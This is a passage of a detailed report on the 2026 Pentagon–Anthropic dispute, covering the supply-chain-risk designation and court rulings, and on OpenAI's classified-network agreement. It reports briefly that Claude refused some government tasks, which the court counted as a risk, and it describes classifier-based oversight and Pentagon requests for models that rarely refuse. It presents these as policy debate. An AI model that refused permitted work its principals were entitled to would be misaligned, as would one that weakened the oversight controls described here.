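The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would stop using Claude. He had allowed up to six months for the change, so the military kept using Claude. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon confirmed that Claude Opus had been key to its preparations for the first strike. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude for purposes including "target identification".

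Neither red line appears to cover this, because Iran is a foreign country and a model that suggests targets to an officer is not a weapon that attacks by itself. An ordinary customer who used Claude for targeting would break Anthropic's public policy, but the military had different terms. If officers have only seconds to review each target, though, there may be little practical difference between software that recommends a strike and software that decides on one.

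Amodei did not object publicly to these uses. When Bloomberg News asked him about the Minab school strike, he said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in it. If Anthropic cannot tell whether Claude contributed to a strike, it cannot check that a person properly reviewed the target.

### What Anthropic's staff did

The only direct report of unease among employees before the refusal comes from one unnamed source, who told Axios in mid-February that Anthropic had to deal with "internal disquiet among its engineers about working with the Pentagon". The source did not say how many engineers were uneasy or what they wanted. The engineers may have objected more to the contracts Anthropic had already signed than to the two restrictions. No Anthropic employee seems to have resigned publicly, refused a task or published a petition over the 2024 exceptions, the Palantir partnership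 or the 2025 contract.

There is better evidence that the company's leaders chose to refuse. The two restrictions had been in the Pentagon's terms from the start, well before any reported disquiet. Amodei negotiated in person, and in a January essay he had argued for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democratic governments. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic had a reason to present its position as a founding belief, because it was suing over its right to speak, but Amodei's essay came before the lawsuit. His statement of 26 February mentions soldiers, civilians and democratic values, but not employees.

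A commercial motive is harder to rule out. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores after the refusal. Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity. But the company could not have counted on the downloads, and Hegseth was threatening to cut it off from every firm that worked with the military, which could have cost it far more than the $200 million contract.

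Amodei explained the decision to employees after making it. In a memo on 27 February, he told them that Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity", and he attacked OpenAI, which had just reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reports that the memo leaked and that he apologised for it. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic that week, but they had no say in what it did.

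The clearest account of pressure from inside Anthropic comes from Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026), which reported in late March that "lots of people" at the company or advising Amodei were pushing him to quietly revive the talks. They thought the two sides had come very close to a deal that should have satisfied both, so they did not necessarily want him to give up the red lines.

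On this evidence, employees did not cause the refusal, though many may have agreed with it and so had no reason to protest. Amodei may also have expected some of them to leave if he signed. Employees would then have influenced the decision without organising, but nobody has reported him saying that he expected departures.

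## The penalty on Anthropic and the two court rulings

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts in its August ruling.

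In *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to their law firm's clients that neither post cited a law. Agencies obeyed anyway, some within hours. State Department officials told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

The Pentagon issued the paperwork the following week. On Monday 2 March Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the designation covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, and that the Pentagon relied on two statutes. On 5 or 6 March (accounts differ) the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

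### What the two statutes require

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table draws on the San Francisco ruling and on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided on 25 September.

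| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
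| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered. The Pentagon's regulations further require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

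Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March for the reason given in the last row of the table. It challenged the two posts and the section 3252 designation in San Francisco, and the section 4713 designation in Washington.

The first orders favored opposite sides. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the actions before her while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the court's docket, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war.

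### The San Francisco ruling

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and first considered Anthropic's free speech claim. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government argued that contract talks involve no protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had been debating the limits on government use of AI, which is a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect.

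For evidence of motive, Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. In his memo, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years, and that the penalties came only after he rejected the contract term. Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. She found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government's lawyers had also written that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract said.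 By that reasoning, signing on 27 February would not have removed the risk.

The timing proves less than Lin suggested, because Amodei's public statement of 26 February was also his refusal. Both posts accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, but the phrase could equally mean holding out for contract terms. The passages about rhetoric and the press are harder to explain as objections to a contract.

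Lin next found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The label damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, so the government owed it notice and a chance to reply first. A reply could have mattered because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, which it has no means of doing. Lin also saw no urgency, since the Pentagon decides when to install new models.

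The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a running system, and now argued that the company might "poison" a future version. But other software suppliers could do that too. The only remaining ground was the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic, and Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or being stubborn over terms.

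Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure was available, but there was no evidence that anyone had considered one. His letters to six congressional committees were identical and left out the required discussion of milder measures. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext, partly because Michael was still pursuing a deal with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation.

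By then the government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin cancelled that order and the designation, and permanently barred agencies from carrying out the president's directive. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the directive violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action.

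### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. President Trump had appointed both.

The majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and this training had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over Claude's use in the Venezuela raid had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

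The raid is the weaker reason, since even Michael thought the existing terms allowed that use. The refusals did happen, but the one the government stressed in San Francisco was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked to fix that problem.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a site that follows disputes over AI, describes the rest of the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person" that could deny a product's function. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the law requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a back door did not change the majority's conclusion, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old models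 "trapped in amber".

Anthropic's other arguments also failed:

- **Milder measures:** Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.
- **Notice:** Any mistake in skipping advance notice did no harm, because the Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June.
- **Due process:** The need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the exclusion.
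- **Free speech:** The Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition. Because the word "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

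The statute's wording gives some support to both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the others may not require malice. But every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, nearly all of them "manipulate" their products in the same way. A supplier's main protection would then be the secretary's own judgment of whether excluding it is necessary.

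### What is in force now

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. That section concerns adversaries, so an honest supplier with firm terms can fall outside it and still be covered by the statute the D.C. Circuit applied, which concerns any person.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin was also reviewing the two posts, which contain the harshest language, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion. But both courts considered Michael's memo. Lin concluded that the Pentagon was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that it was responding to a rejected contract term. They also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had reason to act before hearing from Anthropic.

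As a result, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The rest of the government may use Claude, and military contractors may use it in their other business. Government lawyers had told the San Francisco court that the section 3252 designation did not reach contractors' work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

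On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had apparently not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. Morse's evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and a rehearing would not mean that Anthropic had won.

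In San Francisco, the government had appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin refused to delay the effect of her August decision by even seven days. No appeal of that decision seems to have become public.

### Who supported each side

The D.C. Circuit listed 15 friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries and retired senior officers, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their own names. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined another, led by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression.

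Companies mostly spoke through trade associations. TechNet (2026) and three other industry groups filed a joint brief in Washington. In San Francisco, associations of government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Lin cited this brief as evidence that the penalties would deter others from speaking. The D.C. majority ruled against Anthropic despite the 15 briefs supporting it.

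The government's only supporter was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president. Thayer argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it does not intend sabotage. He said a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but it cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. majority took a similar view of intent.

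### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 per cent. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

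These figures are Anthropic's forecasts in its own lawsuit, and they assume every penalty takes effect. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen and that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the penalties since March. However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic.

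Part of the government also kept working with the company. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model it was first offering for cyber defence, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House staff. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Neither court quantified Anthropic's actual losses.

### What a supplier can still insist on

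Under both rulings, a company can still ask for limits in a contract, and the Pentagon can still reject them. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. The courts disagree about what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

For now, the Pentagon can also bar such a supplier from its contractors' military work. This matters a great deal to Anthropic because the Pentagon had been using Claude through partner firms' platforms. Other agency heads have the same power under section 4713, but they would each have to make their own findings.

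The D.C. ruling also makes it harder for a company to decide whether to train its limits into the model or write them only into the contract. Training a model to refuse is the one safeguard that still works on a classified network, but the majority treated such training as evidence of a supply chain risk. A company that wrote its limits only into the contract could better argue that it cannot deny the military a working product, but it could not enforce those limits itself.

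## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to classified networks

OpenAI banned all military use of its technology until January 2024. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon announced that it would stop using Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks. The agreement contained the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused, along with some limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions. Three days later, after criticism from the public and its staff, OpenAI announced stricter wording on surveillance.

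### The deleted ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version no longer mentioned the military. It prohibited customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons.

OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept reported two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others", but declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use.

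OpenAI soon gave a more specific reason. In a statement reproduced in EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording*, the company said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. OpenAI added that customers still could not use its tools to harm people, develop weapons, destroy property or carry out "communications surveillance".

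OpenAI had a reason to change its blanket ban on military use, since such a ban also blocks harmless projects, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new text emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, and that much weapons and military work is lawful. Lucy Suchman, who had supported Google's protesters in 2018, thought the change let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons in a narrow sense.

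Several OpenAI employees said the Pentagon had used the company's models while the ban on military use was in force, TechRadar reported. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and a contract with the Pentagon.

The table shows how the policy has changed since then, based on OpenAI's October 2025 text and the current version, *Usage policies* (2026).

| In force from | Weapons | Military and national security work |
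|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" | No "military and warfare" |
| 10 January 2024 | Do not "develop or use weapons" | Not mentioned |
| 29 October 2025 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Only with OpenAI's "review and approval"; no automated high-stakes decisions without human review |
| 20 November 2026 | The same | The same approval rule, now also for law enforcement; human review for high-stakes "actions" as well as decisions |

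OpenAI's current policy allows the company to grant chosen partners exceptions to some of its rules, case by case and possibly under written terms. The stricter rules in the weapons column therefore don't, by themselves, show that OpenAI has become stricter overall. Military partners must still keep human judgment over high-stakes decisions and may not carry out mass domestic surveillance. As with Anthropic's policy since 2024, readers can see that exceptions are possible but not who has them.

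### Anduril and the first Pentagon contract

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril announced that they would work together on defences against drones. They aimed to improve the military's ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time" (The Washington Times, 2024). OpenAI would train models on Anduril's database of drone threats. In Anduril's press release (2024), OpenAI said the partnership would help protect US military personnel.

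Employees objected on internal forums the same day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarised messages seen by the Washington Post, some doubted that the company could limit the technology to drone defence. They asked what would stop the military from using it against aircraft with people on board. One employee accused OpenAI of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Others supported the deal.

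Executives replied that the work was purely defensive and that elected governments need the best technology because authoritarian states will build military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. In their reply, the executives explained why OpenAI wanted the work, but not how the company would hold Anduril or the military to defensive uses. The partnership does not seem to have changed as a result.

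In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company said officials planned to use its models for tasks such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The contract documents, released later, describe the same broad prototype work that Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to do.

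The public learns little about such deals. The Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and do not appear on the government's main spending website. Poulson, a journalist who tracks defence contracts, says this is one reason OpenAI's contract with US Cyber Command received so little press coverage.

### The agreement of 27 February 2026

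On 27 February, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with Anthropic on the two disputed uses. That evening he announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explained the decision the next day. The company wrote that the military needs strong models because potential enemies are adopting AI. It had stayed out of classified work until then because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. It also hoped to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies, so it asked the government to offer every company the same terms and opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

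OpenAI named three red lines:

- no use of its technology for "mass domestic surveillance";
- no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems";
- no use for "high-stakes automated decisions", such as a "social credit" system that rates citizens.

OpenAI's published contract terms are narrower. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and tie each limit to existing law or policy.

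The contract says that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this limit applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. If a drone passes the Pentagon's senior reviews and is allowed to attack without a person approving each target, and the directive requires no further human control, this clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing the drone. A second sentence requires rigorous testing before the military deploys AI in such systems, which the directive already required.

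The limit on automated decisions works the same way. It covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". If no rule requires a person to approve a score that ranks residents for surveillance, the contract doesn't require it either.

On surveillance, the contract says that intelligence work will handle private information in line with Pentagon directives and four named authorities: the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which sets rules for wiretaps and similar collection; the National Security Act of 1947; and Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies and which a president can rewrite. The contract also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which might leave room for monitoring under some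 constraint.

The largest gap concerned data the government buys, which had also worried Amodei. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that no law stops agencies from having AI analyse such data in bulk. *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an analysis by the AI policy site Transformer, called the company's assurance on surveillance "misleading at best".

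Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, answered on X that the Pentagon "has no legal authority" to acquire or analyse commercial data on that scale. This was wrong, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). A declassified report from the US intelligence director's office described such purchases. In 2021 the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that lawyers at the Defense Intelligence Agency had approved buying Americans' location data without a warrant.

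OpenAI also said that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it. Officials could sincerely believe this without counting the analysis of purchased records as surveillance.

Another worry was that the government might change the rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing gives the weapons directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control refers to whatever "Department policy" requires, without a date. The missing date matters because the Pentagon is under orders to update the directive, though the unpublished parts of the contract may have firmer wording.

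### How OpenAI planned to enforce its limits

OpenAI's best argument was that it did not have to rely on the contract alone. It said it would run its models only in the cloud and keep control of its "safety stack", the safeguards around them. These include classifiers, programs that flag or block forbidden requests, and OpenAI would be able to update them. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also be involved. OpenAI said this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

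Anthropic had no such way to check what the military did with Claude on classified systems. If OpenAI's arrangement works as described, OpenAI's limits could be easier to enforce than Anthropic's, even though their wording is weaker.

To keep its models out of autonomous weapons, OpenAI relied on not deploying them at the "edge", meaning on a device such as a drone. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need its model on board. Anthropic had rejected this reasoning. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya's summary of an account in The Atlantic, Anthropic's team thought modern military systems had blurred the line between cloud and edge too much for the distinction to be useful. A model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone that flies itself.

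Shoker, OpenAI's former head of geopolitics, thought the word "direct" left another gap. Shoker expected the company to accept the use of its models in an autonomous weapons system and to look for a permitted role for them within it.

It is also uncertain how much control OpenAI has kept. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it. But under the president's June memorandum, the company might need federal approval before updating a classifier to block more requests. Altman told a staff meeting on 3 March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

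### The amendment of 2 March

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Military Will Not Use Tech for Surveillance or Weaponry*, Altman admitted on X on Saturday 28 February that OpenAI had "definitely rushed" the deal and that it looked bad. He then asked Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, to rework it. Two days later, Altman announced new language that OpenAI said it was adding to the agreement.

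| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information" | The Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Purchased data | Not mentioned | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
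| Military intelligence agencies | No exclusion | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) will not use the services without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | No change |
| High-stakes decisions | Barred where the same authorities require human approval | No change |

The amendment restricted the use of purchased data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the earlier text would have left location records, browsing histories and financial information from brokers "up for grabs". Under the new text, an analyst who used such records to rank the residents of an American city would probably break the contract. The Pentagon also accepted a limit close to one it had refused Anthropic, although it kept the right to all other lawful uses.

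Critics soon found weaknesses in the new wording. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies pick up Americans' messages while collecting large amounts of foreign communications. They call this "incidental" collection and regard it as lawful because the Americans are not the target, so a ban on intentional or deliberate surveillance might not cover it.

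Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would call it "surveillance" to build files on private citizens from government and commercial databases. He also didn't believe that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, because they would need such tools for the war with Iran. Carson had an interest in the dispute because he co-founded a political fund that Anthropic partly finances.

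Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said OpenAI could settle these questions only by publishing the contract. He thought OpenAI might have accepted limits it knew were empty, or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms. On 3 March she told one questioner that she was not "obligated to share contract language" and that she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

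The two sides had not signed the new wording when Axios reported it on 3 March. No signed copy seems to be public, though OpenAI presents the amendment as part of the agreement.

### Why OpenAI went back to the Pentagon

The public reacted quickly, and OpenAI risked losing users. Fortune (2026) reported that critics had started a campaign to persuade ChatGPT users to switch to Claude, and that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's store. People covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices with chalk messages attacking the deal. Altman and his colleagues spent the weekend answering questions on X.

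Employees were unhappy too. Many had signed a joint letter with Google staff in support of Anthropic's position. According to Fortune, some of the weekend's posts seemed meant to reassure them. An unnamed employee, quoted in a syndicated report carried by KVIA, said many colleagues accepted the need to support the government but felt the company had rushed a very important contract. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted on the Monday that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". He later said he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds.

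Altman's explanation does not separate the two groups. He first posted it internally for employees and then shared it on X. He wrote that OpenAI should not have hurried to announce the deal on Friday because, although it was trying to "de-escalate things", the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He said publicly that OpenAI wanted to make its position on the purchased data clear because there had been "so much focus on this".

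Public criticism was probably enough to cause the amendment. Lawyers and journalists had pointed out the gap in the contract that OpenAI then closed, and customers were visibly leaving. The employees' known complaints were less specific, and were mostly about how rushed the deal was or whether it was worth making. Still, Altman had reason to worry about staff dissent as well as public criticism, and the dissent added to that criticism once employees began posting under their own names. Staff dissent may have made him act sooner, but there is no good evidence that it determined what he asked for.

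The Pentagon also had little reason to resist the new language. It had just lost Anthropic and needed a replacement, and it had said for weeks that it did not want to spy on Americans. An official told Axios that the language proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

### Staff who still objected

The amendment did not satisfy everyone at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety there, said she wanted "independent legal counsel" to examine the new wording, KVIA reported. The language Altman posted did not mention autonomous weapons, according to KQ2's version of the same syndicated report.

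Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned that weekend. In a statement quoted by NPR (2026), she objected to surveillance of Americans "without judicial oversight" and to lethal autonomy "without human authorization", and wrote that these were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She said her concern was with the process, not particular people, and expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team".

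OpenAI told NPR that the agreement offered a workable way to support national security and made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". This promise was broader than the company's published red lines, which covered only "mass" surveillance and the use of its technology to "direct" such weapons.

Kalinowski seems to be the only senior employee who publicly cited the agreement as a reason for leaving. She resigned after the amendment, so her resignation cannot have caused it, and no later change to the contract is known.

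Altman defended the deal to staff partly by arguing that if cautious companies withdrew, less cautious ones would take over. According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he said another company, which he suggested might be xAI, could tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

OpenAI's presence might improve the safeguards on the work the Pentagon gives it. But if OpenAI forbids a task, the Pentagon can still send it to xAI, which had already accepted "any lawful use" terms. OpenAI's decision also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic, which weakened the position of the one supplier that had refused.

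### The released contract papers

In September 2026 The Intercept published documents it obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, and discloses this in its reports.

One document, dated 27 February, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees install and use the system. The Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. OpenAI had presented its cleared staff as a safeguard, but their job under the contract is to make the system useful. That work might also put them in a good position to notice misuse, though an engineer assigned to help a commander could find it difficult to report that commander.

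The same document has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of its text, so it could give OpenAI strong powers or almost none. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks.

The most disputed document is P00003, a version of the contract. Its list of what OpenAI was to deliver includes testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that a separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

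OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the final contract did not contain this language. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government gave conflicting accounts of whether the document was the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that it was the signed version, but withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without saying when. The agreement of 27 February has a section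 with the same heading on "Mission Models", but its text is redacted too.

A filing mistake is plausible, and OpenAI's denial is unambiguous. Even if the document was a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse. Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards", but a model could stop refusing routine military questions, such as how a missile works, and still refuse to compile a watch list of Americans. Such a model might be consistent with OpenAI's promise in February not to supply models with their "guardrails off".

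Since the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in September, suppliers have also had a reason to train their models to refuse fewer requests, whether or not a contract requires it.

### The July principles

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published a set of national security principles, which it said also applied to its existing Pentagon work. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or oversight. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes OpenAI's February restrictions as "consistent with" the principles.

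That is easier to accept for the contract than for the red line on weapons. Under the principles, appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the duration and the other limits on a system's use. Within those limits, a weapon could apparently choose and attack targets by itself, which would make it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. The contract may allow OpenAI's models to direct such a weapon if Pentagon policy does, but the February red line, as worded, does not.

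OpenAI also wrote that it does not categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations. It said the distinction between offence and defence is not the right dividing line, because the same operation can count as either. Executives had used that distinction in December 2024 to reassure employees about Anduril, and the employees had doubted it would hold.

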